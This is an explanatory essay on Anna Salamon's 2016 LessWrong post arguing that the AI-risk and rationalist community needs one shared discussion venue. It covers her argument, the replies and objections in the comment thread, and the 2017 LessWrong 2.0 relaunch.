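# Anna Salamon's 2016 argument for a single shared place to discuss AI risk

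## What did Salamon argue, and what prompted her?

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the safety of advanced AI, founded it in 2009, and for some years people who worried about AI risk did much of their arguing there. By 2016 most of its best-known writers had gone elsewhere. On 27 November 2016 Anna Salamon, who then ran the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a small organisation that taught reasoning skills, posted an essay on the site asking those writers to come back. *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* argues for one shared venue where a community posts and replies, and where each member can assume the others have read the main posts.

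### A site that began as a reading list

LessWrong's origins help explain why a plea about the survival of humanity concerned a blog. According to the site's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky started a mailing list and a chat channel around 2001 and grew exasperated with how badly, in his view, the people on them reasoned. He then worked on AI safety directly but made less progress than he had hoped. He decided to first teach the reasoning skills he thought the research required, until a culture existed that could keep producing researchers while he returned to AI safety.

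From November 2006, Yudkowsky did this teaching on Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main author was the economist Robin Hanson. He wrote essays almost daily and grouped them by theme, to be read in order. In early 2009 he moved them to a new site, LessWrong, as its first content, so newcomers there had a reading list from the start. (LessWrong's own history dates the move to February, while the encyclopedia on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates it to early March.) Members called these essays the Sequences, and they later became a book, *Rationality: A-Z*. According to the LessWrong team's *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the essays drew the readers and writers who made up the community.

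Salamon was an early writer on LessWrong. In November 2010, in *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn’t) help*, she told people who wanted to reason better to read the Sequences and the best current threads, then post their own thinking so others could find mistakes in it. By the autumn of 2016 she was executive director of CFAR, which she had co-founded. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, lists a recommended grant of $111,757 from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, for work that included a reasoning workshop for 45 promising AI students.

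Her new job was also one reason LessWrong had less new writing. Activity on the site peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day, and around 2013 many core members stopped posting because other projects and their own blogs took up their time. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the site's most popular essayist after Yudkowsky, opened Slate Star Codex in 2013. Yudkowsky moved mostly to Facebook. Others went to Tumblr or Twitter, and members began calling the scattered community "the diaspora".

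A survey from the spring of 2016 gives an idea of how far this had gone. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Two* reports that 84.6% of those who answered had not commented on LessWrong in the past year. When asked where they were active, 832 of 1,950 people chose Slate Star Codex, 353 chose LessWrong, 350 chose rationalist Tumblr and 150 chose rationalist Facebook. They could choose more than one. The organisers had deliberately advertised the survey outside the site, so some of the contrast with earlier years comes from who filled it in. But the advertising also brought in 3,083 respondents, about twice as many as the previous survey, which suggests the community was still active. Only 216 of 1,646 people said they would not consider rejoining the site.

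### What prompted the post

Salamon opened by saying that the view was her best bet, but that she used to think differently and could not produce an argument that would have persuaded her earlier self. She told readers to be "somewhat suspicious" of the view until someone could. She named no single event that prompted the essay, but at the end she thanked Michael Arc (formerly Michael Vassar) and Davis Kingsley for pressing related points on her in conversation. She also reported that several people, including Sarah Constantin, Ben Hoffman and Valentine Smith, had recently mentioned plans to post on LessWrong more. So the essay was partly a public announcement of something a group of friends had already begun.

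Six days later Salamon published *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, which announced that her own organisation, CFAR, would concentrate on AI safety. Her reason was that such work was "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" than by the number of people who endorsed it. Epistemology here means roughly how a group forms and corrects its beliefs. If so, improving how existing supporters think together would help much more than recruiting new ones. Her plea for LessWrong looks like the same reasoning applied to a website, though she did not present it that way.

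### The six steps

Salamon set the argument out as a numbered list, which in condensed form runs:

1. The world faces a "deadly puzzle" and needs "something like a miracle of good thought" to have the odds of survival one would want.
2. This small community (aspiring rationalists, effective altruists, people trying to prevent human extinction) has a shot at seriously helping.
3. To do so, it must probably find a way to think together in which later thought builds on earlier thought.
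4. A single conversation helps with that.
5. A single set of posts that everyone in the conversation ought to read, and can assume the others have read, helps to make it a conversation.
6. The community used to have this, on LessWrong, and has lately lost it.

From there she concluded that it was worth seeing whether LessWrong, or some similar place, could do the job again.

Salamon expected the second step to sound like hubris and gave it a long footnote. Her main evidence was that AI risk had become a fairly respectable subject, which she credited largely to Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others in these circles around 2008. She added, as a more controversial claim, that the same people had probably found useful ways to approach the problem itself, and that their forecasting habits resembled those that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found to work. Her main evidence shows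 success at getting the problem noticed rather than at solving it. It also fits poorly with the later steps, because AI risk gained much of its respectability from 2014 onwards, helped by Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, while LessWrong was emptying out. Salamon could fairly answer that the thinking dated from earlier, when the conversation was still in one place.

In a second footnote, Salamon defended the idea that a small group could contribute something on so broad a subject. She wrote that small intellectual circles have often made concerted progress, though she named none, and that even if someone already knows the relevant facts, a fairly small group still has to pull them together and apply them to AI. The second argument is stronger because it doesn't require the community to be cleverer than anyone else.

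For the third step, Salamon's list of things to think about starts with technical problems in AI safety. It also includes the surrounding context, meaning more or less anything about how the world works that might open a way to survival, and thinking itself, from individual skills to the norms of discussion. A forum for technical safety research alone would cover only part of this list.

### What she meant by a conversation

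Everything after the third step of the argument depends on Salamon's slightly special use of the word "conversation". In a conversation, as she used the word, people can reply to one another, rely on shared terms and shorthand, and build on arguments that the group has accepted as probably valid. When someone points out an apparent error, the others either take it into account or answer it. She contrasted this with many people thinking separately and occasionally taking inspiration from each other, which is a reasonable description of a network of blogs.

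The obligation to answer criticism is the hardest condition to meet. Any comment box allows replies, and jargon spreads by itself, but this obligation only works if the critic's post has reached the people who keep making the mistake, and if bystanders know about the post and will object. This is why Salamon complained that there was no longer any one place where a well-upvoted post would reliably get readers and responses, and where others would call out an author who later ignored the evidence in it. Without such a place, she thought, arguments and replies tend to turn into "a series of non sequiturs".

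Old LessWrong did not always meet this standard either. In the comments under the post, one longtime member defended telling newcomers to "read the sequences", saying it had saved everyone a lot of trouble because regulars did not have to debate each person who asked whether anything is real. Another replied that people who followed the advice too often found their own objection already in the comments below the essay, unanswered. Relying on a common text can thus make it easy to dismiss objections that nobody has answered. Salamon wanted a shared venue to prevent this kind of failure, but it happened in the venue she held up as the model.

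Salamon judged what the community had lost by whether you could assume that all five aspiring rationalists at a gathering had read particular posts. The spring 2016 survey allows a crude check. About 23% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and 10% had never heard of them. The chance that five respondents picked at random had all read that much is below one in a thousand. This supports her claim about 2016, but the 2014 figure was only about 28%, which puts the chance at roughly one in 540. The comparison is unfair to her in some ways, since 2014 was already past the peak, people who go to gatherings are keener than people who fill in surveys, and she was talking about well-known posts, not the entire series. Still, probably only a committed core had ever done the reading that everyone had supposedly done.

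### How strong the claim was

The title suggests a stronger claim than the text supports. Salamon calls a single conversation "pretty helpful" and says a common set of posts "really helps", but she never calls either indispensable. Her language is firmest on the danger to the world and the need to think cumulatively, and softens as she approaches the subject of the website. Someone could accept the first three steps of her argument in full and still think that good blogs with plenty of links between them would do. The last three steps could also hold for a group unconnected with AI risk, such as beekeepers, but the first three add a reason to go to some trouble over a shared conversation.

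Salamon was also open to using a site other than LessWrong. In a third footnote, she considered the EA Forum and Arbital, a new site that aimed to improve online explanation and debate. She was "substantially more excited" about LessWrong than about the EA Forum because people on LessWrong felt free to discuss a broad range of subjects, which she thought the task required, and because the Sequences were already there and easy to link to.

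### The request

Salamon asked readers to post, comment and read on the common site. She promised to do more of this herself, "at least for a while", to see whether the site could get going.

Salamon's reasoning was economic. She suspected that most of the value of a shared venue goes to the community and very little to the person who writes the post or comment. A blogger with an audience gives something up by writing on someone else's site, while the benefit is spread across many people. If writers consider only their own interests, too few will take part. So she suggested that people treat posting there as an act of civic virtue and count it towards the effort they already spend on making the world better.

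She added in brackets that this holds at least if the community can build up to actually having a single venue. The condition matters because a writer who moves back to an empty site alone makes the effort but produces almost none of the benefit, so the duty is only as strong as the expectation that others will come too. Salamon did not say how many would be enough. She asked anyone who disagreed to explain why, arguing that this would itself help build a common stock of arguments about how to think together. Many people did. In the site's archive, the post has 365 comments and a score of 176 points from readers' votes. No other post from that month has more than 72 points.

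### Constantin's companion piece

About three hours before Salamon's essay went up, Sarah Constantin, a blogger and former regular, posted "A Return to Discussion" on the same site. "A Return to Discussion" argues for the same practical step, but out of concern that people were no longer willing to argue in public at all. Salamon's worry was that the community's thinking was no longer building on earlier ideas.

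Salamon had noticed that acquaintances who once kept a proper blog had become afraid to post on it and preferred to chat on social media. Her favourite example was Scott Alexander, who had moved from LessWrong to LiveJournal, then to his own blog, and then to Twitter and Tumblr, hoping in vain to find a place isolated enough that nobody would notice how good he was. She acknowledged that this was based on impression and hearsay and that she had not tracked any trend.

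She thought that moving from blogs to social networks, from long pieces to short ones, and from searchable archives to a feed that scrolls away all helped writers escape accountability. A blog post stays up under its author's name, and anyone can point out its flaws, whereas a throwaway remark in lower case, with a layer or two of irony, signals that the author was never really trying. She didn't think a wish for privacy explained the move, because social networks are often less anonymous than blogs. Fear of trolls is real, but even single tweets attract many trolls, and that fear doesn't explain why people would write shorter pieces or give up searchable archives.

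Constantin acknowledged that open discussion is unpleasant. Technical threads fill up with opinionated beginners, personal ones fill up with strangers who assume they are welcome, and people quarrel endlessly over trivial things. She called these necessary evils. In a public space anyone can question prominent people, as Socrates questioned aristocrats, but nobody can if those people retreat to private circles. She praised the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for patiently debunking cranks, even though it was a poor use of his time from a selfish point of view. Like Salamon's civic virtue, this work benefits everyone but is done by only a few people, and Constantin also described the problem as a tragedy of the commons.

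The two essays differ on one point. Constantin wanted well-known writers to spend more time explaining themselves to people who seem clueless or uncool, while Salamon wanted a place where people could assume that everyone had read the main posts. Adding essays to the required reading serves Salamon's aim but shuts out more of the newcomers Constantin wanted to reach. Neither writer addressed this conflict, and it hardly mattered at the time because LessWrong had too few newcomers and too few regulars. Constantin recommended the site to her blog's readers and announced that she would crosspost all her future blog posts to it.

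## Why would one venue work better than a network of blogs?

In most of the comments under *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, people assumed that LessWrong needed repair and argued about how to do it. Elo, a regular who had already put a lot of work into fixing the site, doubted that the community needed one central place. He cited "Crony Beliefs", a recent essay by the blogger Kevin Simler about beliefs that people hold for social advantage. LessWrong had only a link to the essay, yet people across the diaspora were talking about it.

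Elo described the scattered sites as a mesh network, in which people pass on the articles they think are worth sharing and those articles become part of what the community knows. A year later an article might be hard to find on LessWrong, he wrote, but anyone active in the diaspora would still remember it.

### The chance that everyone has read it

Elo had addressed Salamon by name, and she almost certainly wrote the reply. She agreed that good ideas mostly spread, but she was concerned with what a writer can do once an idea has spread. She explained this with a rough probability argument.

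Let p be the chance that one person has read a particular post. A writer who wants to build on that post needs several things to be true together:

- The reader has read it, which has probability p.
- The writer knows that the reader has read it, which she put at about p².
- This is true of enough of the audience that the writer need not laboriously guard against being misunderstood by the rest. She put this at "maybe" p³, depending on how many readers count as enough.
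- All of this holds again for every other post the writer wants to rely on.

She concluded that a healthy conversation needs "p^4 or something" to be large. Taking the fourth power at face value, and multiplying again for each extra post, gives these chances:

| Chance that one person has read a post | Relying on one post | Relying on two | Relying on three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
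| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |

Even if nine in ten people have read each essay, which any blogger would consider a great success, someone who builds on three of them has only about a 28% chance that everyone in the discussion has read all three. For even odds, about 94% of people would need to have read each essay. So essays could circulate widely, as Elo said, and arguments could still fail to accumulate, as Salamon said.

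Salamon offered this only as a sketch and said she wished she knew how to model it more coherently. The biggest problem is that multiplying the probabilities assumes that whether someone has read one post is independent of whether they have read another, but real readerships overlap. Suppose half the community reads everything and the other half reads nothing. Then p is 0.5 for every post, but the chance that a random member has read all three is also 0.5, not the 0.125 that independence would give. A writer who knows which members are in the first half can use all three posts freely when writing for them.

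The step about the audience isn't really a multiplication either. Suppose a writer is satisfied if at least 80 of 100 readers know a post. If each reader independently has a 90% chance of having read the post, the writer is almost certain to reach 80. If the chance is 50%, the writer is almost certain to fall short. The benefit therefore rises sharply near the level of readership the writer needs, and a half-revived LessWrong might produce very little of it.

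The overlap somewhat helps Elo's side, because a dozen blogs with the same loyal readers would do much of what a shared venue does. Slate Star Codex, the most popular site in the spring survey, came closest to this in 2016. Nearly all its regular commenters would have read the latest post. But Scott Alexander wrote the posts, so other people could comment on his essays and couldn't put their own in front of the same readers.

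### Why links are only a partial substitute

The second part of Salamon's answer concerned common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters most when somebody is wrong. Suppose a hundred people have read a good refutation of a popular argument, but each thinks that few others have seen it. None of them has much reason to speak up when someone repeats the argument. If they all saw the refutation at the top of a page they shared for a week, any of them can bring it up and expect support. The duty to answer criticism, which Salamon considered part of a conversation, depends on that expectation.

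Elo asked Salamon to explain the problem again without the word "percolated", which she had used for the spread of ideas. He still didn't see why it was serious. He wrote that people can cite a famous essay just by naming the concept, and an obscure one by naming the author and adding a link.

A link solves the problem for a reader who is willing to stop and follow it. But the writer can't tell from the link how many people did, and a post that depends on three long essays may require an hour of reading first. A critique can also link to the essay it criticises, but that link doesn't alert people who read the essay last year and have been repeating its claims since.

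One commenter tried the linking approach on the phrase "motte and bailey", which people in the diaspora often used to accuse each other of advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when somebody objected. The explanation they usually linked to was a Slate Star Codex post full of political examples, so linking to it in a discussion about something else risked starting an argument about politics. Someone else replied that the proper source was a philosophy paper.

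The same commenter considered writing a neutral explanation or keeping a dictionary of the community's terms, but suspected that newcomers would ignore a dictionary just as they ignored the Sequences. The commenter thought the community needed a norm that people who hadn't read certain things were not proper members, but admitted that this sounded ugly.

In December 2016 Hoffman pointed out, in *Canons (What are they good for?)*, that academic journals work without everyone having read the same works. Authors review and cite earlier research, and readers can look it up. Hoffman, one of the friends who had told Salamon they planned to post more, thought this also shut out fewer outsiders than a required reading list does.

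Science is a serious problem for the claim that cumulative thinking needs one venue, since it is the best example of cumulative thinking and has no single venue. But the blogs lacked much of what makes the academic system work. Hoffman noted that they had no stable archive and no equivalent of Google Scholar for finding later pieces that cited an earlier one. They also had no editors or referees who could make an author deal with an objection before publishing. People could fix these problems without bringing everyone back to LessWrong, but in 2016 nobody had.

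Hoffman also separated three benefits that people tended to lump together when they asked for a common canon. The first is a shared set of skills and norms, which he compared to a liberal arts education. He thought this took a great deal of work to create, as the Sequences had taken about a year of Yudkowsky's time. The second is a stock of specific results that nobody has to work out again, for which citation is enough. The third is that people discuss the same thing at the same time, as they do with a television series. Critics then have to respond while everyone is discussing a post, rather than putting it off because the post will always be online.

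A shared front page does this last job very well, and it is the easiest of the three to provide. Hoffman doubted that it would produce deep work by itself. He thought deep work required people to do research on their own and then come back with what they had found.

### Two candidates for one position

A shared venue also has to be a Schelling point, an option that people choose without coordinating because each expects the others to choose it. LessWrong had an advantage because everyone in the diaspora already knew it. One supporter of the revival thought its reputation for nitpicking and utopianism added to this advantage, since returning would show that the community was embracing its roots.

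Arbital's developers soon announced in the thread that they were turning their own site into a discussion platform. One commenter welcomed this as two chances to succeed, and another replied that each site would make the other a weaker Schelling point. Both commenters were right, because a second project is insurance against bad software or management, but while both sites are running, nobody can be sure which one others will use.

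Arbital's developers agreed with much of Salamon's diagnosis in their plan for the site. They thought people could join a complicated discussion already under way only if its settled conclusions and terms were easy to find. They wanted rough ideas and finished theories on the same platform, with labels showing how firmly an author held a view, because they thought separate platforms with different expectations would fragment the discussion. They also planned to grow slowly, by invitation, to protect quality. That is a sensible way to start a forum, but an invitation-only site cannot, at least at first, be the place that everyone is assumed to read.

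### Was this community worth reading first?

Another commenter had "serious doubts" that the rationalist community was so much wiser than everyone else that its members should read each other at the expense of outsiders. Groups have an obvious bias towards thinking well of themselves, and the commenter wanted strong evidence before attributing the proposal to anything other than that bias.

The best-known reply compared LessWrong to economics. Economists mostly cite other economists, which probably reflects some in-group bias, but it "hasn't fatally wounded economics". Someone then brought up the Austrian School, a branch of economics that relies heavily on deduction from first principles, as a clear case of the bias, which weakens the comparison a good deal. Both healthy and stagnant fields can cite mostly their own work, so the survival of economics doesn't show which kind LessWrong resembled.

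A commenter involved in the 2016 survey complained that the community had more or less ignored Philip Tetlock's latest research on forecasting. The commenter thought members treated it as a good book that Slate Star Codex had reviewed, and that most had probably never heard of his Good Judgment Project. This was only an impression, and the commenter regretted not including a survey question to test it. The complaint is still awkward for Salamon, who had cited the community's resemblance to Tetlock's good forecasters as a reason to take the community seriously.

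This doubt doesn't challenge the reasoning about p and common knowledge, since a group can coordinate its reading well and still read the wrong things. But it could defeat Salamon's request, because if members would have learned more elsewhere, a shared venue does more harm the more attention it attracts. One partial answer in the thread was that a revived site could attract people beyond the old crowd.

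Required reading makes the danger worse if nobody revises it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Canons (What are they good for?)* used Hoffman's example of Objectivism, the movement that formed around Ayn Rand's novels, and wrote that a fixed canon is great for giving people ideas in common but terrible for finding out what is true. In Salamon's thread, someone proposed treating the Sequences as version 0.0 and rewriting them, partly because cults don't revise their doctrine. Somebody would still have to write the revision, though a central site would make it easier to announce.

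Shared vocabulary has a similar weakness. Suppose a believer says that God is just the order and love in the universe, but also believes in a supernatural being who punishes enemies. Someone trained to spot a motte and bailey may name the fallacy and end the discussion. According to one commenter, the believer may sincerely be looking for common ground, and there may be a defensible position between the two statements that nobody will now look for. All jargon carries assumptions like this, and people who use it fluently stop noticing them.

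The reply was that a name also makes an idea easier to correct. Effective altruists had adopted the term "replaceability" for the idea that, if you turn down a job, someone else will do much of the same good in your place. They later decided they had given it too much weight in career advice and explicitly toned it down. The critic answered that terms, like mathematical symbols, let people use a concept without thinking it through each time, but accepted that the benefit to a community might outweigh this drawback. That seems fair, and the objection is a reason to revisit old definitions occasionally. It also applies to a network of blogs with shared slang almost as much as to a single site.

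### Small circles and large movements

Some people doubted that new ideas came from large forums. One commenter thought LessWrong had been good at spreading ideas, but that smaller groups meeting in person had produced most of them. A few people chosen for their ability and interest in Salamon's "deadly puzzle" might therefore make more progress in a space of their own. Another commenter thought it was too early for a single discussion, because people with each worldview needed room to test their ideas against reality before arguing with the others.

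Brian Tomasik's *Why I prefer public conversations* gives some support to both sides. Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, reported that many of his richest insights came from written conversations with friends, some on public forums and some in private messages. But he urged people to hold discussions in public unless they were sensitive. Even a minor public remark can reach far more people than a private one. In Salamon's thread, one user estimated that more than 270 people had read an obscure comment of theirs with a score of two points.

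If small circles produce most of the ideas, a forum of thousands is a poor place to look for new ones. But the circles still need somewhere to publish their results so that outsiders can find mistakes the members missed. Salamon could accept this division of labour and keep most of her argument. It would seriously weaken her case only if people in the circles stopped publishing.

A contributor to a new group blog, Map and Territory, objected that no movement that reaches a large part of the population has a single source. A movement may begin with one, the contributor argued, but it succeeds when thousands of people spread its ideas in many places. This is a plausible account of how ideas spread, but Salamon wanted a way for a fairly small group to work out answers to a hard problem. Having thousands of people repeat an idea may do little to improve it.

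The same writer argued more persuasively that a single source has power over its readers, because those who dislike its editorial choices have nowhere else to go, while in a network they can read another blog. A network also has no single point of failure. At the time, a banned user was using false accounts to downvote people on LessWrong. A former moderator reported that the moderators did not have the tools to stop it, but bloggers elsewhere could carry on as usual.

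### More than anyone can read

The hardest objection to answer came from a commenter who broadly agreed with Salamon. A large community will want detailed discussions of technical AI safety, good habits of reasoning, personal productivity, the cost-effectiveness of charities and many other topics, and nobody can follow them all. The commenter proposed a separate forum for each topic, with careful curation to show newcomers the best material.

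Salamon's third step makes this problem worse because she wanted the conversation to cover almost anything about how the world works. The more subjects it covers, the less of it any one person can be assumed to have read. In response, a defender of the post proposed that everyone read a small central core and that people working on a topic also keep up with that topic. As the community grew, the core would stay small enough to follow, and the standard for getting into it would rise.

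The first commenter accepted the division but didn't think LessWrong's format suited the core, because it was very unclear how much of the site members were supposed to keep up with. The commenter thought a curated selection with a definite boundary would be better, ideally on the same site as the topic forums.

This exchange refutes the strongest version of the proposal, in which everyone reads all the main posts. A more modest version is still possible, in which everyone reads the same selection. But if members can keep up with five posts a week and the community writes fifty, nine posts in ten never become common ground. Someone also has to choose the five, which brings back the worry about editorial power.

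With personal feeds, nobody has to choose what everyone reads. One commenter said that the existing LessWrong was boring, but that a version showing only their 25 favourite writers would be exciting. Someone replied that if everyone sees a different page, nobody can assume that others have seen the same arguments. The commenter suggested a compromise in which people choose their own feeds but feel some social pressure to also read a general "best of" list. A network of blogs could have such a list too, if enough people agreed on which one to read.

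A shared site has a clearer advantage for people who don't yet know anyone. One well-connected member described a friend who had written a book and wanted to tell the rationalist community about it. The member could only suggest posting on LessWrong, which few people still read, and offer to use their own position to help. An author without such a friend would have had to work out who mattered on Tumblr, Facebook and various blogs, get to know them, and hope they passed the message on. Even the well-connected member had often wanted to address the whole community and had not known how.

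Elo's example, "Crony Beliefs", spread because people who were already connected saw it and liked it. The example's main weakness is that if equally good essays by unknown writers had failed to spread, nobody in the thread would have heard of them.

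## How far did the post bring about LessWrong's revival?

Salamon's post revived LessWrong for about two weeks. The lasting relaunch came in September 2017, with new software and two people working on the site full-time. Salamon helped bring it about, but other people had been trying to rescue the site since at least 2015, and some of what they needed had little to do with her argument.

### What the commenters thought was broken

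In the comments under *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, a user called Alexandros gave the longest list of the site's faults, beginning with ownership. Yudkowsky had set the culture of the site and left, but as far as Alexandros knew he still had a veto over it. The page had three logos at the top, and a visitor couldn't tell which organisation was in charge. A software company, Trike Apps, maintained the site part-time for free. Alexandros thought this was only marginally better than having no team, since the lack of one would at least encourage somebody to form one.

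He also blamed the code, a heavily modified copy of Reddit's from about 2008. Another commenter, a professional web developer, had once tried to add a page where moderators could see who had voted on a comment. After four to six hours, the developer was only starting to understand the code, expected to need another 10 to 15 hours for this small change, and gave up. Estimates of the cost of fixing the software ranged from about $10,000 to more than $100,000.

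The missing page mattered because the banned user was downvoting people from fake accounts. Moderators could delete comments and ban accounts, but they couldn't reverse votes already cast or find accounts that voted and never commented. A former moderator said that a replacement account took about ten seconds to create, and that the user automatically downvoted women and anyone who disagreed with him. Trike Apps cited privacy when moderators asked for the voting records, and it's awkward to make demands of a company working for free. The former moderator regretted never asking Yudkowsky to settle who had final authority.

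Alexandros's most radical proposal was to stop hosting essays. He argued that strong writers like their independence, and that LessWrong had lost Robin Hanson on its first day by requiring people to post on the site if they wanted a discussion there. He wanted to archive the old site and replace it with a link aggregator like Hacker News, where users submit and discuss links to articles elsewhere. A blogger supported this, noting that when the same essay appears on a small blog and on LessWrong, Google tends to rank the LessWrong copy and treat the blog's as a duplicate, whereas a link sends readers to the blog.

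An aggregator would give everyone the same front page, which is much of what Salamon wanted. But it would leave the comments split between LessWrong and the author's blog, so a reader of one might never see a refutation posted on the other.

### Why writers stayed away

Ryan Carey, another commenter, thought Salamon had underestimated how much writers gained by posting elsewhere. He listed four problems:

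- LessWrong looked worse than modern sites such as Medium.
- Posts on it were less likely to spread widely.
- Its commenters were more critical and less polite.
- Academics in machine learning and policy thought less of a piece that appeared there.

The one attraction he could weigh against all this was a community with unusually well-informed opinions about the future. He doubted that a few friends promising to post more often would be enough.

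Salamon accepted the first point as a fault worth fixing. She resisted the second because she thought most posts were better off with a settled readership. She wanted to keep the useful part of the third criticism and drop the rest. She called the fourth a bad sign and didn't know what to do about it.

Carey proposed that bloggers sign a form pledging to post on LessWrong if, and only if, 200 people signed. When the list was full, an email would tell them all to start. He compared it to the Free State Project, whose members promised to move to New Hampshire once enough others had done the same. The pledge addresses the weak point in Salamon's appeal to civic virtue, because nobody has to be the first to write for an empty site. Asked whether it would work, Carey answered "Maybe." Salamon liked the idea but thought people could simply begin posting and build momentum. Someone else recalled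 that a similar plan had supposedly been under way before and had produced nothing.

Even if a pledge gets 200 people to start on the same day, it can't make them continue. One commenter who was already recruiting bloggers for the revival said good writers tend to have little civic virtue, and suggested renting a house for a weekend so they could develop ideas together, which would at least be fun.

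Another commenter quoted the organisers of the 2016 survey, who summarised what respondents said would bring them back as "Content, content, content". The organisers warned that no improvement to the software would remove the need for it. If they were right, most of Alexandros's list would have done little to bring people back.

### A dictator, by acclamation

Alexandros had also called for a "benevolent dictator for life", open-source programmers' title for the person with the final say over a project. Salamon replied by nominating Matthew Graves, who used the name Vaniver, and proposed giving him authority over the site's norms, features and fundraising. Graves was already a moderator with technical access, but she suspected he was deferring to people who spent little time on LessWrong.

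About ten people backed him. A few worried that he was winning because he was well known, or pointed out that he hadn't agreed to do it. Graves said he was holding off so that people could suggest someone else.

A vote in a comment thread couldn't transfer a website, and Alexandros asked who had the power to appoint anyone. Salamon answered that she could find the people who did and start the conversation. She named Yudkowsky, the head of Trike Apps, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. She also liked the idea of handing over the domain name. Her offer to start the conversation may have done more for the site than her six-step argument. Few of the many regulars who could explain why LessWrong needed an owner could also get all the existing owners to discuss it.

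### The first two months

On 19 January 2017 Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, assessed progress in *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1*. Some old-timers had been very active for a week or two. Decent posts had continued after that, but they were less inspiring, and the comments weren't good enough to encourage anybody. Arnold couldn't tell whether people needed to try harder or try something else. He wondered whether LessWrong should carry only the big ideas and leave detailed discussion to places like Facebook, where conversation was easier and the owner of a page could delete annoying comments.

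Some of the content had come back without any repairs to the site, but the excitement had faded anyway. This counts against the view that LessWrong lacked only good posts. Graves thought the effort had arguably lost momentum when the site responded to the downvoting by disabling downvotes for everyone. One regular badly missed downvotes because there was now no way to hide poor material.

Gordon Seidoh Worley, a blogger, gave a reason closer to Carey's. He shared links to LessWrong but didn't want to write for it, because outsiders didn't respect the site and he hoped to reach a wider audience.

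The layout also worked against Salamon's purpose. LessWrong had a section called Main for important posts and another called Discussion for everything else, and nearly all new writing went into Discussion. On Feedly, a popular service for following websites, about 11,000 people subscribed to Main and 96 to Discussion. Feedly was only one way of following the site, but a gap that large means most subscribers weren't receiving most of the new posts. Salamon's essay, by contrast, went into Main, and one regular who read only Discussion missed it there and found it through Facebook.

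Under Arnold's review, Graves announced that he and his colleagues were setting up an organisation with LessWrong as its main project, and that they had given up on the old code. He estimated, optimistically, that they would be ready to move the database in two weeks and that the move would take another week, but said he didn't know what to multiply this by to make it realistic. The first full copy of the old posts on the new site dates from May, and the public couldn't use the site until September.

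### What Habryka set out to build

By then Oliver Habryka was doing most of the work. In mid-September 2017, after about four months of programming and dozens of user interviews, he published a long plan for what the team called LessWrong 2.0. Ben Pace was running the project with him, and Graves and Arnold helped part-time. They had $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad, an Arbital developer. The total was close to the higher guess in Salamon's thread. The project legally belonged to CFAR, Salamon's organisation, rather than to the new body Graves had described.

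Habryka copied all six of Salamon's points into the plan and called them very important to him. But his account of the decline was closer to Alexandros's. He argued that any online forum decays unless someone works to prevent it, so people should ask why LessWrong would ever have succeeded. He said nobody had the motivation, authority and money to fix its problems, and each person had vaguely expected someone else to do it.

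This explains the downvoting very well, because everyone knew about it for years and nobody could act. It explains the loss of writers less convincingly. One commenter in Salamon's thread mentioned two rising authors, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares, who both stopped posting regularly after MIRI recruited them. A better-run site would probably have lost them too, because LessWrong existed partly to produce people who would work on AI safety, and it lost some of its best contributors when it succeeded.

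Habryka thought the biggest remaining obstacle was that the community couldn't build common knowledge, and here he was plainly working from Salamon's essay. People had good discussions on Facebook and could neither find nor remember them a week later. He compared the community to a physics with no journals and a single textbook, now ten years old. Several features of the new site followed from this:

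- The front page gave a prominent place to a core set of books, which members could add to or replace over time.
- Any user could arrange posts into a sequence for others to read in order.
- Moderators would pick about three posts a week that they wanted the whole community to know.
- The site recorded how much of each sequence a person had read, and anyone who finished one could show a badge beside their name.

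The badge almost directly addresses Salamon's probability sketch, because a writer who sees it no longer has to guess whether the reader displaying it knows the material. It helps only with readers who choose to display it. One prospective user also pointed out that opening a page doesn't prove anyone understood it, and suggested adding quizzes.

New posts would appear first on the author's page, and moderators or trusted users could then promote them to the front page. Votes from users with more karma would carry more weight. The first formula used the base-5 logarithm of a user's karma, so a vote was worth two from a user with 25 karma and five from a user with 3,125. Habryka and Arnold were also building tools to cancel all of a user's votes, which moderators had lacked in 2016.

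For writers who wanted independence, the team chose nearly the reverse of Alexandros's aggregator. In *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, Habryka, Pace and Graves (2017) offered to copy trusted authors' blog posts to the site automatically and in full, and to let those authors moderate comments on their own posts. The second offer gave writers what Arnold had admired on Facebook. But it is hard to reconcile with Salamon's hope that critics could force an author to respond, because an author who moderates the comments can remove the criticism.

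### Scott Alexander's eight doubts

Scott Alexander, whose return would have mattered more than almost anyone's, had recently explained on Reddit why he was sceptical. In condensed form, his reasons for LessWrong's decline were:

1. Yudkowsky could make decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like parts of one philosophy. When other people wrote about them, the site became a random bulletin board.
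2. He could avoid being either boring or an obvious crackpot. Most writers fell on one side or the other, and somebody always complained.
3. His subjects attract real cranks and make sensible people look like cranks.
4. Members began to parody themselves, with jargon-filled posts that embarrassed everyone nearby.
5. The site mixed highly accomplished engineers with bright, confused teenagers, and little appealed to both.
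6. The rule against politics was vague, enforcement was poor, and one user turned the voting system on his opponents.
7. Few people felt confident enough to post in Main, so everything ended up in Discussion.
8. The site got a reputation as a place for clueless newcomers, which kept everybody else away.

Alexander thought the rescue projects addressed the eighth problem and half of the seventh. He expected them to fail because they ignored the first six.

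Habryka replied that he had spent as much time on the first five as on the sixth and seventh. He compared weak posts to the naive things undergraduates say about their subject. People learn by saying such things and hearing why they are wrong, so a community with new members will always have some weak posts. Top commenters had told him they took three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often, and six to eight to feel comfortable posting often. His solution was to let beginners write without making everyone else read what they wrote.

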